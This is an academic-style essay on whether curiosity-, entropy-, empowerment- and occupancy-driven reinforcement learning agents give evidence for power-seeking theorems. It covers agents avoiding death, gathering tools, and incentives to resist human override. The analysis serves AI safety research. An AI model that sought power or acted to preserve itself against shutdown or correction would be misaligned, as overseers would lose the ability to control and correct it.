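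How much an observation should change someone's belief in a hypothesis depends on how well the alternatives predict the observation. The likelihood ratio, which measures this, is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the odds one should assign it after the observation.

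There are three main rivals to the practical hypothesis as an explanation of why an exploration agent survives and gathers things.

Training runs vary, so a study that covers many games is likely to produce some misleading results by chance. Suppose that in each game there is a 5 per cent chance that an agent will appear to avoid death by luck alone. The large curiosity study covered 48 Atari games. If the games are independent, the chance of at least one such result is 91 per cent, so someone who looks for a striking example afterwards will nearly always find one.

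Game design could also explain why agents that explore without reward survive and gather resources. Designers tend to put new screens behind hazards and new materials behind tools because that makes games worth playing, so an agent that reaches anything interesting will have survived and gathered things on the way. This is only partly a rival explanation, since Turner and colleagues also trace power-seeking to the structure of the environment. But the practical hypothesis extends beyond games, and a pattern that depends on designers making survival worthwhile may not appear elsewhere.

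**The objective itself.** In many games, curiosity alone could produce survival even if most other objectives did not favour it.

Suppose a reader initially gives the practical hypothesis a 30 per cent chance (odds of 3 to 7) and thinks that, if it is true, a curious agent will avoid death with probability 90 per cent. The reader then learns that the agent did avoid death. The numbers below are invented, but they illustrate how much the reader's conclusion depends on which rival hypotheses the reader has considered.

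| Rivals the reader has considered | Probability of survival if the hypothesis is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10% | 9 | 79% |
| Chance and game design | 45% | 2 | 46% |
| Chance, game design and the objective itself | 90% | 1 | 30% |

Every row has the same observation and the same prediction. A reader who considers chance the only other explanation will be nearly convinced of the practical hypothesis. But a reader who notices that curiosity itself rewards survival learns nothing about the hypothesis from the observation.

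The ratio of 1 isn't just a product of the numbers I picked. Once we know what an agent maximises and how its game works, we can try to predict its behaviour from those facts, and learning how many other reward functions favour the same behaviour adds very little. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that shuts itself down because it values shutdown at 3 and the best states in the two rooms it could enter at 2 and 1. If we swap the 3 with the value of a state in one of the rooms, the resulting agent enters that room instead. Many such swaps exist, but none of them changes what the original agent does.

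Thorstad considers a more charitable reading, on which the count shows what similar agents would have been like. An agent that seeks shutdown would be lucky, since slightly different training could easily have given it one of the permuted sets of values. He doubts that this follows. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think a different upbringing could easily have switched the two numbers. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations that favour crime, but it doesn't make him much more likely to commit a crime.

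I think this objection is weaker for exploration agents than for the well-taught agents Thorstad has in mind. A novelty bonus contains no moral teaching, and small changes to it can change what an agent finds rewarding. But he is still right that we can't infer which objectives training is likely to produce from the number of permutations alone.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

The theorists expect their results to apply to real systems for reasons that don't depend on exploration agents. Turner and colleagues note that reinforcement learning research aims to push learned policies towards optimality, so a result about optimal policies describes roughly where the field is heading. Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that agents are near-optimal and speculate about how power-seeking might arise in advanced systems. They suggest that a capable trained agent may pursue goals represented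 inside it, and that different reward settings would train different goals into it. If so, most reward settings would produce agents that tend to seek power. Thorstad (2024) quotes this passage in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* and objects that it goes well beyond what Turner and Tadepalli proved and needs its own argument.

Turner has since become a sharp critic of his own theorems. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) argues that in reinforcement learning as engineers now practise it, reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network. It doesn't follow, he argues, that the trained network wants reward or plans to get more of it. He says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because he had assumed that trained networks do want reward.

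Turner also objects to counting arguments. He borrows an example in which a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked problems, out of 100 million possible ones. Such networks do learn to add in practice, but a naive count would predict that they fail on new sums, because almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets most of the remaining problems wrong. Training doesn't pick at random among the functions that fit the data, so one can't predict its result by counting them. Turner calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments," referring to his own two papers on power-seeking.

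That seems too harsh on the mathematics, which is still correct about optimal policies, but fair as a warning about trained agents. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan towards goals of their own. To use them that way, an experimenter would need to know what goals, if any, an agent had learned. A curious Atari agent may have learned to jump over skulls simply because jumping led to reward during training, without its network representing curiosity as a goal.

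This criticism also makes experiments more important. If we can't learn what training produces by counting reward functions, we have to train agents and look at what they do.

A separate dispute concerns which objectives people will choose. Thorstad calls the theorems "designer-neutral" because they assume almost nothing about the people who build the agents, whereas we want to know what will happen given the choices those people make. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good reward functions, but reply that it may still be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney adds that if agents do have a default tendency to seek power, it is at least difficult to be very confident before deployment that training has removed it. Thorstad answers that this difficulty has to be argued for and not assumed. Exploration agents offer a little evidence here.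 Their designers generally chose the objective without trying to encourage or prevent survival, so the agents show what one such objective leads to when nobody is trying to make it safe.

Thorstad also thinks the argument for existential risk needs a much stronger claim than any of these, namely that many agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. A perfect experiment with game agents could show that they pursue survival and tools. But we would learn very little about how much they would sacrifice for them, unless the experiment made the agents give something up to get them.

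Tarsney is more sympathetic to the theorists. He describes the case made by Thorstad and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow as mainly negative, since they find a lack of support for convergent power-seeking but don't show that it doesn't exist. His own model drops the assumption that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards. It gives the agent a tree of choices and chance events and lets it value the final outcomes in any way. He concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but that it may be of limited use for prediction because power doesn't rank every pair of options. He expects better predictions for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If he is right, small-scale games are an awkward place to look for power-seeking, since a player with a wooden pickaxe is far from having that much power.

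The theorists and the sceptics disagree about survival. Gallow considers agents with randomly selected desires and finds that they lean towards preserving their desires and keeping choices open. But according to Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, a paper on why an AI system might resist human override, Gallow doesn't think such an agent is more likely than not to promote its own survival. Clark answers that we can see the value of survival without counting goals, because shutting an agent down early sets back any goal that takes time and needs the agent to keep running. Clark concedes to Gallow that this gives only the direction of an incentive, not its size, so it doesn't yet predict behaviour. The argument also applies less clearly to a game that restarts after every death, since the agent itself keeps running.

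Clark suggests a sensible standard, which is to claim power-seeking only where someone has proved or measured it. Clark lists three such settings: optimal policies under symmetric distributions of reward, learned goals assumed to fit the agent's training, and small grid-based environments where researchers have measured the incentives. Clark leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as something to avoid. A curious agent in an Atari game doesn't clearly belong in any of these settings, because its policy is not optimal, nobody knows what goal it has learned, and its reward keeps changing as it learns.

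## Checking whether an exploration objective falls under the theorems

The power-seeking theorems assume that an agent's reward function stays the same. Most exploration objectives violate this assumption. For example, a curious agent's reward changes as it learns. Empowerment satisfies the assumption, but an agent that maximises empowerment is useless for testing the theorems because having options is already its goal.

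In the theorems, the agent's total reward is a sum over states:

total reward = Σₛ (discounted visits to s) × R(s)

For the theorems to apply, R(s) must be the same on the agent's first visit to s as on its thousandth, whatever policy it followed to get there. Total reward must also be linear in visits, so doubling the visits to a state doubles the reward from it.

Turner and colleagues seem to assume that exploration objectives can take this form. They say that one reason someone might not know a future agent's reward function is not knowing the exact form of its intrinsic motivation, but the curiosity method they cite as an example does not fit the formula.

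*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) sorts exploration objectives by what they are computed from. Curiosity objectives use the agent's predictions, entropy objectives use the distribution of states it has visited, and competency objectives use the relationship between its choices and their outcomes. The categories overlap, but each raises a different problem for the theorems.

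### Rewards that fade with learning

The agents in the large-scale curiosity study received their prediction error as reward:

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is the current image, a is the action and x′ is the next image. The function φ compresses an image into a list of numbers, and the network f is trained to predict that list. Burda and colleagues identify two reasons why this reward drifts. f improves with training, and in some versions φ changes too. A fixed, random φ removes the second cause, but they accept the first as unavoidable because anything new becomes familiar.

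Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use a prediction problem that has nothing to do with the future. A network g with random weights, which never change, turns each image into a list of numbers. A second network ĝ learns to imitate it on the images the agent has seen, and the reward is the remaining error:

r = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖²

The error is large for images unlike those in the agent's experience. Since g always gives the same output for the same image, coin tosses and television static do not produce endless reward. At any given moment, the reward also depends only on the image, so if the image shows the whole state, it is a reward function over states, though a little more training changes that function.

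Different random networks g do not give a varied sample of reward functions, because the agent gets its reward for unfamiliar images whichever g it has. No choice of g rewards it for staying somewhere familiar, whereas many members of an orbit would.

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, start from expected information gain. Their agent, Plan2Explore, learns a model of its environment and looks for experiences that would improve the model. The quantity they want it to maximise is

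I(h; w | s, a) = H(h | s, a) − H(h | w, s, a)

where h is the next image in compressed form, w stands for the correct settings of the model, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The term H(h | s, a) is the agent's total uncertainty about what it will see. The term H(h | w, s, a) is the uncertainty that would remain even if it knew the correct settings, as with a fair die. The difference is what the agent can still learn.

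To approximate this, Sekar and colleagues train five small networks on the same prediction task and reward the agent where they disagree:

D(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) × Σₖ (μₖ(s, a) − μ̄(s, a))²

K is the number of networks, μₖ is the prediction of network k, and μ̄ is the average of these predictions. With enough data, the networks all converge on the average outcome, so the disagreement falls to zero even where the outcome is random.

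In a finite environment, the theorems about death don't predict whether an ideal agent will avoid a terminal state if its bonus fades to zero wherever it goes. The theorems concern average reward over an unlimited future, and such a bonus averages zero whatever the agent does. Dying and living therefore give the same average reward, and the theorems don't count ties.

Plain prediction error behaves differently in a random environment, because some error always remains. Once f has learned all it can, the reward becomes a fixed function of state and action, so the theorems' assumption holds. But the agent then spends its time wherever the outcome is noisiest, such as in front of the television in the maze.

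One way to try to bring these objectives back under the theorems is to freeze the reward at some point in training and ask what would be optimal if it never changed. Plan2Explore does something similar at every training step, when it improves its policy inside its current model, using the current disagreement as the reward. But the frozen reward is a single function that is high exactly where the agent has not been, and nothing suggests that it is typical of its orbit.

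The other way is to include the agent's experience in the state. Suppose the bonus is 1/n on the agent's nth visit to a place, a rule that researchers have used in small environments. If "in the cave for the third time" and "in the cave for the fourth time" are separate states, the bonus is a fixed function of the state. But the counts only go up, so no state ever recurs and there are infinitely many states. Turner and colleagues assume finitely many, and their result about terminal states compares states in which an agent could stay for ever, which don't exist here. Most permutations of this reward would also have nothing to do with novelty. One might reward the third visit to the cave more than the first.

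#### What death costs a curious agent

The bonuses above are never negative, so if the training algorithm treats death as the end of all reward, death is worth zero, the lowest possible value, and any future with some novelty is better. In the theorems, by contrast, a terminal state has its own reward, and some permutations make it the best state.

Burda and colleagues note in the curiosity study that, with an end-of-episode signal, an agent rewarded 1 for each step it is alive can score highly in some games, including Breakout, without any other goal. If its rewards are negative, it tries to end the episode as quickly as possible. An end-of-episode signal combined with non-negative rewards therefore makes survival part of the objective.

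Without the signal, dying carries no fixed penalty. In the random network distillation paper, Burda and colleagues describe a player attempting a risky move to reach a secret room. The real penalty for a "game over" is having to replay the familiar opening. Whether that outweighs the appeal of the risky move depends on the game, so the experiment at least doesn't guarantee that the agent will try to survive.

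### State entropy

The state entropy of a policy is

H(d) = −Σₛ d(s) ln d(s)

where d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s. It is zero if the agent spends all its time in one state, and reaches its maximum of ln N if it divides its time evenly among N states. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, study it as a goal for an agent in an environment without reward. The formula does not change as the agent learns, but it is not linear in visits.

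Turner and colleagues' two-room example, described earlier, shows the difference. Call the two states in the right-hand room X and Y. The agent can stay in either for as long as it likes or move between them. Suppose it starts in X, and the rewards are x for X and y for Y. In the long run, its options compare as follows:

| Policy | Share of time in Y | Reward per step | State entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
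| Stay in X | 0 | x | 0 |
| Alternate between X and Y | 1/2 | (x + y)/2 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Move to Y and stay | 1 | y | 0 |

Alternating yields the average of x and y, which is never greater than the larger of the two. Staying in the better state therefore beats alternating if x and y differ, and all three policies tie if they are equal. So no reward function makes alternating the only optimal policy, even though it has the highest entropy of the three.

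Discounting doesn't change this. Alternating puts a share γ/(1 + γ) of the discounted visits on Y, which is more than the 0 from staying in X and less than the γ from moving to Y and staying. Total reward is linear in this share, so either staying in X or moving to Y and staying is always at least as good as alternating. Turner and colleagues leave behaviour that is never uniquely best out of the futures they count. That is reasonable for reward maximisers, but it excludes behaviour that an entropy maximiser might choose.

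In the left-hand room, the agent can stay in only one of the two states and has to leave the other right after entering it. If the state it has to leave has the higher reward, alternating between the two is optimal. An observer who saw an agent alternate there could not tell whether it was maximising reward or entropy.

The problem also arises with more than two states. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that curved objectives like this one, including pure exploration, cannot be expressed with a reward function that stays fixed over time. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) also proves that redefining the rewards cannot in general turn such a problem into a standard one.

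Hazan and colleagues get around this by using a sequence of reward functions. In each round, their algorithm estimates how often the agent visits each state, sets a reward that is higher for rarer states (roughly −ln d(s)), finds a nearly optimal policy for that reward, and adds it to a collection. Each round is an ordinary reward problem, but the reward depends on all the earlier rounds.

In the room with X and Y, if the first policy stays in X, the next reward is higher in Y, and the next policy moves to Y and stays there. The collection ends up with about equal weight on staying in X and staying in Y. At the start of each run, the finished agent picks one policy from the collection and follows it throughout. Over many runs it spends half its time in each state and reaches the maximum entropy, although it never alternates within a run.

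Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, measure entropy within a single run instead. An agent that stays in one state then scores zero, while one that alternates between two states scores ln 2. They show that maximizing this entropy generally requires a policy that depends on the agent's history, whereas the theorems consider only policies that depend on the current state.

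State entropy also makes options valuable by definition. Swapping the names of states doesn't change entropy, so if the futures on the right contain a copy of those on the left, any spread of visits possible on the left has an equally even counterpart on the right. The highest achievable entropy on the right is therefore at least as high as on the left. Having more options is always at least as good for entropy, whereas for reward functions this is guaranteed only for most members of an orbit.

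### Empowerment and POWER

Empowerment measures how much an agent's next n actions can determine what it observes afterwards. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, writes it in a form equivalent to

Eₙ(s) = max I(next n actions; observation n steps later)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing the actions would tell someone about the observation. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, including random ones. In a deterministic environment where the agent observes the full state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states it can be in after n steps.

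Empowerment depends only on the environment's rules and the horizon n, not on what the agent has already seen or which policy it is following. An agent with Eₙ(s) as its reward therefore has a fixed reward function over states, as the theorems require. But this reward directly favours staying alive and picking up useful tools. A dead agent can reach only one state, so its reward is log 1 = 0, while a tool that opens up new places within n steps raises the reward. If an empowerment maximiser avoids death and picks up tools, we learn that it is maximising its objective competently, but we learn nothing about other objectives.

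Empowerment differs from POWER, which averages how well an optimal agent could do over many reward functions. In Appendix A of their paper, Turner and colleagues object that someone has to choose empowerment's horizon n arbitrarily, while POWER uses the agent's own discount rate γ. In one of their examples, the empowerment of a state depends on whether n is odd or even and doesn't converge as n grows, whereas POWER has a limit as γ approaches 1.

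They also describe two states that have the same empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control. An analogous case is a traveller who chooses one of two inns for tonight and then settles for good in one of two towns. In one country, each inn has one road, and the two roads lead to different towns. In the other, both inns have roads to both towns. Empowerment is one bit in both countries at every horizon, because the traveller can choose either inn for tonight and either town after that.

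But the traveller can combine the better inn with the better town only in the second country. With γ = 1/2 and independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER is about 0.62 in the first country and 0.67 in the second. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that measuring control over whole trajectories instead of single observations could fix empowerment. Even without that change, POWER and empowerment will usually agree on death and simple tools.

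### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that an agent's goal should be to keep generating varied sequences of actions and states. Under this maximum occupancy principle, the agent maximises the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ [α H(action | state) + β H(next state | state, action)]

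The first entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's choices are, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are. The weights α and β set the relative importance of the two entropies. The reward for being in a state depends on how the agent behaves there, so the reward function is not fixed.

A dead agent has only one action, "stay", and one possible next state, so its action and state entropies remain zero forever. Entropy can't be negative, so no state is worse than death. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that their framework implicitly contains a survival instinct.

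The demonstration uses a grid of four rooms with a food source in a corner of each. The agent can move in eight directions or stand still. It loses one unit of energy per step and can store up to 100. In one set of runs, a visit to a food source restores 10. The agent wandered through all four rooms when it had energy to spare, and moved towards food with little or no randomness when energy ran low. An agent with food as its reward spent most of its time near one source, while a random walker died before seeing much of the grid.

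Here food is plainly instrumental, since the formula doesn't mention it. But Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues worked out the best policy from the known rules of the grid, so this agent didn't have to discover that food was useful. They also chose an accounting that makes death costly. They discuss a variant that measures how far the agent's choices depart from a default policy, such as acting at random. If β is zero and the default is uniform, the reward at each step becomes

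H(action | state) − ln(number of available actions)

This quantity is never above zero, and an agent that acts at random gets zero in every state, including death. The random walker that starved is therefore optimal, so subtracting one term has removed the incentive to eat.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to agents that can't see everything that matters. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners, either of which may be empty. It can check a source only by going there, so between visits it tracks the probability that each contains food. It can hold at most 30 units of energy, and a meal adds 15.

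Above about 15 units the agent roamed widely, and below that it headed for food. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared it with an agent based on active inference, a theory in which agents seek preferred outcomes and informative observations. At a setting where the two agents had similar lifespans and chose about as randomly, the occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. An empowerment agent with a five-step horizon stayed near one source because it couldn't look far enough ahead to account for the other.

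The experiment shows that agents with different objectives survive in different ways, but it doesn't test whether an agent given no reason to survive would develop one. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set the value of every zero-energy state to zero before computing the occupancy policy, and they gave the active inference agent an explicit preference against running out of energy. Kiefer argues that the way the occupancy agent's designers divide the system into actions and states implicitly imposes a comparable constraint.

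### One fork, several objectives

The pickaxe fork from earlier illustrates the differences. Dying leads to one place, going on without the pickaxe leads to two, and taking it leads to five. Suppose that after the fork, the agent can stay put or move to any other place in its branch at each step, but can't return to the fork. The occupancy agent has α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, and the other rows cover the long run.

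| Objective | Die | Go on without the pickaxe | Take the pickaxe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewards drawn at random, one set per agent | 12.5% | 25% | 62.5% |
| State entropy averaged over many runs | 12.5% | 25% | 62.5% |
| State entropy within one run | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Empowerment | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Maximum occupancy | 0.00005% | 0.03% | 99.97% |

The top row describes a population of agents, while the second describes a single agent over many runs. The single agent's entropy is highest when it spends equal time in all eight places, so it has to die in one run out of eight. The percentages match exactly because both calculations count places. Someone who saw this agent take the pickaxe in 62.5 per cent of its runs might think this confirmed the prediction about reward functions, but the agent has only one objective and no reward function.

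The occupancy agent assigns a branch with k places the value ln k/(1 − γ) and chooses it with probability proportional to e raised to γ times that value. With γ = 0.9, the odds of choosing branches with one, two and five places are 1 to 2⁹ to 5⁹. The agent prefers the pickaxe much more strongly than the theorems would suggest because each additional place adds to its reward at every later step, whereas a reward maximiser uses only the place with the highest reward.

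### Thorough exploration can destroy an agent

The objectives so far mostly favour survival. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a result that seems to conflict with this pattern. Their agents receive an ordinary reward between 0 and 1 from the environment at each step, but have to explore because they don't know how the environment works.

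The theorem concerns agents that are asymptotically optimal. An agent is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense if, in any environment a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position. The environment never restarts, may have infinitely many states, and may be only partly observable. Cohen and colleagues also assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to nearly maximal reward forever.

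Under these assumptions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability. One such event is the agent's own destruction. If that becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, because an agent that can do much in the real world can normally find a way to destroy itself.

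The proof first shows that the agent must never stop trying any sequence of actions. Suppose it stopped trying some sequence after the tenth attempt. There is an environment that looks identical up to that point, but where an eleventh attempt leads to maximal reward forever. The agent can't rule this environment out, and its guarantee must hold there too, so the agent can't stop after ten attempts or any other number.

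If the sequence carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction on each attempt, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500. With no limit on attempts, its chance of survival falls to zero.

This doesn't contradict the power-seeking theorems. Turner and colleagues consider policies that are optimal for an environment's actual rules, so these policies don't need to step off a cliff to find out what happens. The agents that Cohen and colleagues consider don't know the rules and must allow for the possibility that something very good lies at the bottom.

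The standards of success also differ. Asymptotic optimality requires only that the agent eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. A destroyed agent that can no longer affect its reward meets that standard, because no policy could do better from there. By Turner and colleagues' standard, the policy that got it destroyed may have been a terrible choice from the start.

An agent that maximises expected reward given its beliefs can also decline to explore this thoroughly. Cohen and colleagues describe one that can take a safe action with a reward of 1/2 per step or try another that may some day start giving a reward of 1. It initially believes there is an even chance that the other action will never do so. With a discount rate of 0.9, trying that action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets no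 reward, it estimates a 1 in 103 chance that the action will ever give one. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, less than the safe 0.5, so it stops. An agent that gives up on risky experiments in this way loses the guarantee.

None of the exploration agents in Atari or Crafter has such a guarantee, and their games restart, so the theorem doesn't predict that they will die. It still counts against the idea that exploring and surviving naturally go together. The theorem also applies to items, because picking up a pickaxe and throwing it away are both events. An agent that tries everything will do both if it keeps getting the chance, so picking one up is weak evidence that its objective favors owning one.

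### What each objective can test

The table assumes the agent maximises its objective competently. "Restart" means the game begins again after death and the agent receives no end-of-episode signal.

| Objective | Fixed reward over states? | What it alone predicts about death | What it alone predicts about items | Value as a test of the practical hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | No, it changes as the network learns | With a restart, avoids death if the opening is dull; if reward ends at death, avoids it by construction | Uses items while their effects are hard to predict | Some with a restart, as one example of instrumental survival |
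| Random network distillation | No, it depends on the image but fades with familiarity | As above | Seeks items that look new or lead to new sights | Some with a restart, but close to prediction error |
| Expected information gain (Plan2Explore) | No, it fades to zero even where outcomes are random | Avoids death if dying cuts off more learning than it provides | Tries items until it knows what they do | Some with a restart, but again only one kind of objective |
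| State entropy | No, it is not linear in visits | Permanent death: accepts it in some runs if entropy is averaged over runs, avoids it if measured within one | Seeks items that lead to more states | Little, since a wider range of states is already the goal |
| Empowerment | Yes, once the rules and horizon are fixed | Avoids permanent death | Takes items that increase its control within the horizon | None for survival or options |
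| Maximum occupancy | No, it depends on the agent's own policy | Avoids permanent death, which has the lowest possible value | Gathers what it needs to keep acting, such as food | None for survival; shows that food can be instrumental once survival is part of the goal |

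## Judging the evidence on survival from Atari games

Most of the evidence that curious agents avoid death comes from Burda and colleagues' large-scale study of curiosity. They mainly wanted to know how well such agents play, so their main results are game scores. They tested the agents in 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two robot simulations and two 3D mazes. Each result is normally an average over three training runs with different random seeds.

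Burda and colleagues tested four ways of compressing the images that the agent has to predict, and ran two of them on all 48 Atari games. One used a network with fixed random weights. The other trained a network to infer which action the agent had taken between two images, so that the network would represent the parts of the screen that the agent controls.

The agents scored higher than a random baseline in 75 per cent of the games with the trained network and in 70 per cent with the random network. For most of the training period, the figures were 71 and 67 per cent. Luck is a poor explanation of the scores as a whole. If curiosity made no difference and the games were independent, the agents would beat the baseline in at least 36 of 48 games (75 per cent) less than once in 2,000 tries.

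We can't tell from the scores how many of these agents learned to avoid death, though, because a score can rise when the agent lives longer or when it does more in the same time. Burda and colleagues plot episode lengths for only eight of the Atari games and Mario. They write that in practice the agents avoid dying, but they don't say in how many games.

Breakout is their clearest case. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the game goes on. When the player runs out of lives, the full wall comes back. The agent has seen that wall many times and predicts it well, so it gets more intrinsic reward by keeping the ball in play.

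When Burda and colleagues ran 2,048 copies of Mario in parallel instead of 128, the agent got through 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. It must have stayed alive for long stretches to do this.

When the agent played Pong against the computer, its games kept getting longer after its score had levelled off, and Burda and colleagues conclude that it was maximising bounces, not points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that the emulator malfunctioned and changed the background colours at random. The player can't die in Pong, so these agents were only prolonging a situation that gave them reward.

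In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random agents. Burda and colleagues suggest that this happens when the score has little to do with exploring, or when the agent explores badly.

### Death without an end-of-episode signal

Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal because, with a bonus that is never negative, it would have made death the worst possible outcome. When an agent died, the learning algorithm used its estimate of future reward from the start of the next game, as it would for any other next state. They add that earlier experiments without game reward had neglected this point.

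Some later agents trained without game rewards have also learned to stay alive. In *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning*, Santana, Costa and Colombini (2023) trained agents on 18 Atari games with intrinsic reward only, but treated death as the end of the game throughout. Their agents outscored a version of the earlier curiosity method in 16 of the 18 games. In Atlantis they averaged 47,540 points, compared with 9,800 for the curiosity method and about 10,000 for random play. Santana and colleagues explain that the agents learn that death ends the episode early and fight to stay alive so that they can discover new states. But their bonus is a squared distance, which can't be negative, so ending the game at death penalises dying directly. This makes their agents much weaker evidence of instrumental survival than those in the curiosity study.

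### What a restart does to the theorems

Turner and colleagues use Corollary 6.14 to argue that optimal agents tend to avoid immediate death in Pac-Man. The corollary applies only if the player can never leave the "game over" state, so it doesn't apply to death in a game that restarts.

A single death in such a game does not reduce the best long-run average reward that an agent with a fixed reward function can achieve. Suppose the game has finitely many states and the agent can get from any state to any other, if necessary by dying. Let g(s) be the best average reward per step that the agent can achieve over an unlimited future, starting from s.

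1. Take any two states, s and s′. An agent in s can travel to s′, and in a finite game it can do this in a finite number of steps on average.
2. Once there, it can act optimally. The journey has no effect on an average over an unlimited future, so this plan earns g(s′). The best plan from s is at least as good, so g(s) ≥ g(s′).
3. The same argument with the states swapped gives g(s′) ≥ g(s), so the two are equal.

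Let s be the opening screen after a death, and s′ the state the agent would have been in if it had dodged the ghost. The highest possible long-run average reward is the same from both states, whatever the reward function. The two states therefore tie for every reward function in every orbit, and the theorems' counts exclude ties.

In Pac-Man with a true "game over", step 1 fails because a dead player can't leave the "game over" screen. The player's average reward after death is therefore fixed at the reward for that screen, while a living player can still choose among thousands of long-run outcomes.

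The assumption that the player can get from any state to any other is reasonable for most Atari games, because the player can return to the opening by losing and get from there to any state that comes up in play.

The argument implies that an agent loses nothing by dying once, but not that it loses nothing by dying repeatedly. If an agent's reward function favours a place beyond the ghost, the agent has a reason to learn to dodge, because it can never settle there if the ghost kills it every time. Other reward functions make repeated dying optimal. Burda and colleagues warn in their paper on random network distillation that if game reward carried on across restarts, an agent could collect some points near the beginning, get itself killed and repeat this for ever.

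Discounting complicates matters because it makes an agent care about delay. For example, suppose an agent is at position 60 in a corridor numbered 0 to 100, and the game starts at 0. At each step the agent can move one position either way, stand still, or die, which puts it back at 0 on the next step. The 101 reward functions that each reward a single position form one orbit. If death is final instead, "game over" is an extra state, and the orbit has 102 members.

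| | Death is final | Death restarts the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Dying now is best for 1 of 102 and worse for 101 | Dying now makes no difference for any of the 101 |
| Discounted reward | Dying now is best for 1 of 102 and worse for 101 | Dying now is best for 30 of 101 and worse for 71 |

The 30 reward functions in the last cell reward positions 0 to 29, which the agent reaches sooner by dying than by walking back. If the agent can only move forwards in the corridor, it can reach the 60 positions behind it only by dying, so 60 of the 101 reward functions make it best to die at once.

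So a restart can turn a nearly unanimous preference for survival into a modest majority for survival, a tie or a majority for death, depending on the discount rate and the layout of the game.

### Boredom with the opening

A curious agent has no fixed reward function, so these counts don't cover it. But we can estimate what death costs it at a given moment. Suppose that it currently earns a bonus of b₁ per step, and that after dying it would spend L steps replaying the opening for b₀ per step before getting back to where it was. If we treat b₀ and b₁ as constant, the discounted loss from dying is

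(b₁ − b₀) × (1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and a replay of 200 steps, the loss is about 87 times the difference between the two bonuses. The agent should avoid death if the opening is duller than its current surroundings, and should die on purpose if the opening is more interesting. The formula doesn't include the number of options open to the agent.

Even this reason to survive disappears if the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward, because a fading bonus averages zero whatever the agent does. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example in which the average is zero even though the total bonus grows without limit. A curious agent's tendency to avoid death therefore depends on the novelty it can still find within its planning horizon.

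The formula also leaves out any novelty in dying itself. In the random network distillation paper, Burda and colleagues plot the novelty bonus during an episode of Montezuma's Revenge in which the agent passes through 17 rooms. The bonus jumps at several meaningful events, including losing a life and narrowly escaping an enemy. If the jump from dying is larger than the loss from replaying the opening, the agent does better by dying.

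### An agent that plays with danger

The same paper describes an agent that kept returning to hazards in Montezuma's Revenge. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another Atari adventure game. They suggest that these dangerous states are still novel to the agent because they are hard to reach and it has seen few of them.

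This agent received game reward as well as the novelty bonus, so it isn't a pure exploration agent. In training, "game over" counted as the end of the game reward but not of the novelty bonus, which should have made the agent more cautious while it still had points to win. By the time it started playing with skulls, it had few points left to win, so the novelty bonus was probably driving its behaviour.

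An agent has to be good at staying alive to jump over a skull repeatedly. But one that valued survival as a means to future reward would normally avoid the skull unless it had to get past it. The danger itself seems to have attracted this agent, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency towards self-preservation.

For comparison, the team trained a Montezuma's Revenge agent whose bonus came from ordinary prediction error. It moved back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so near the boundary the agent could never predict which room it would be in next. Its reward came from this randomness, and its survival was a side effect.

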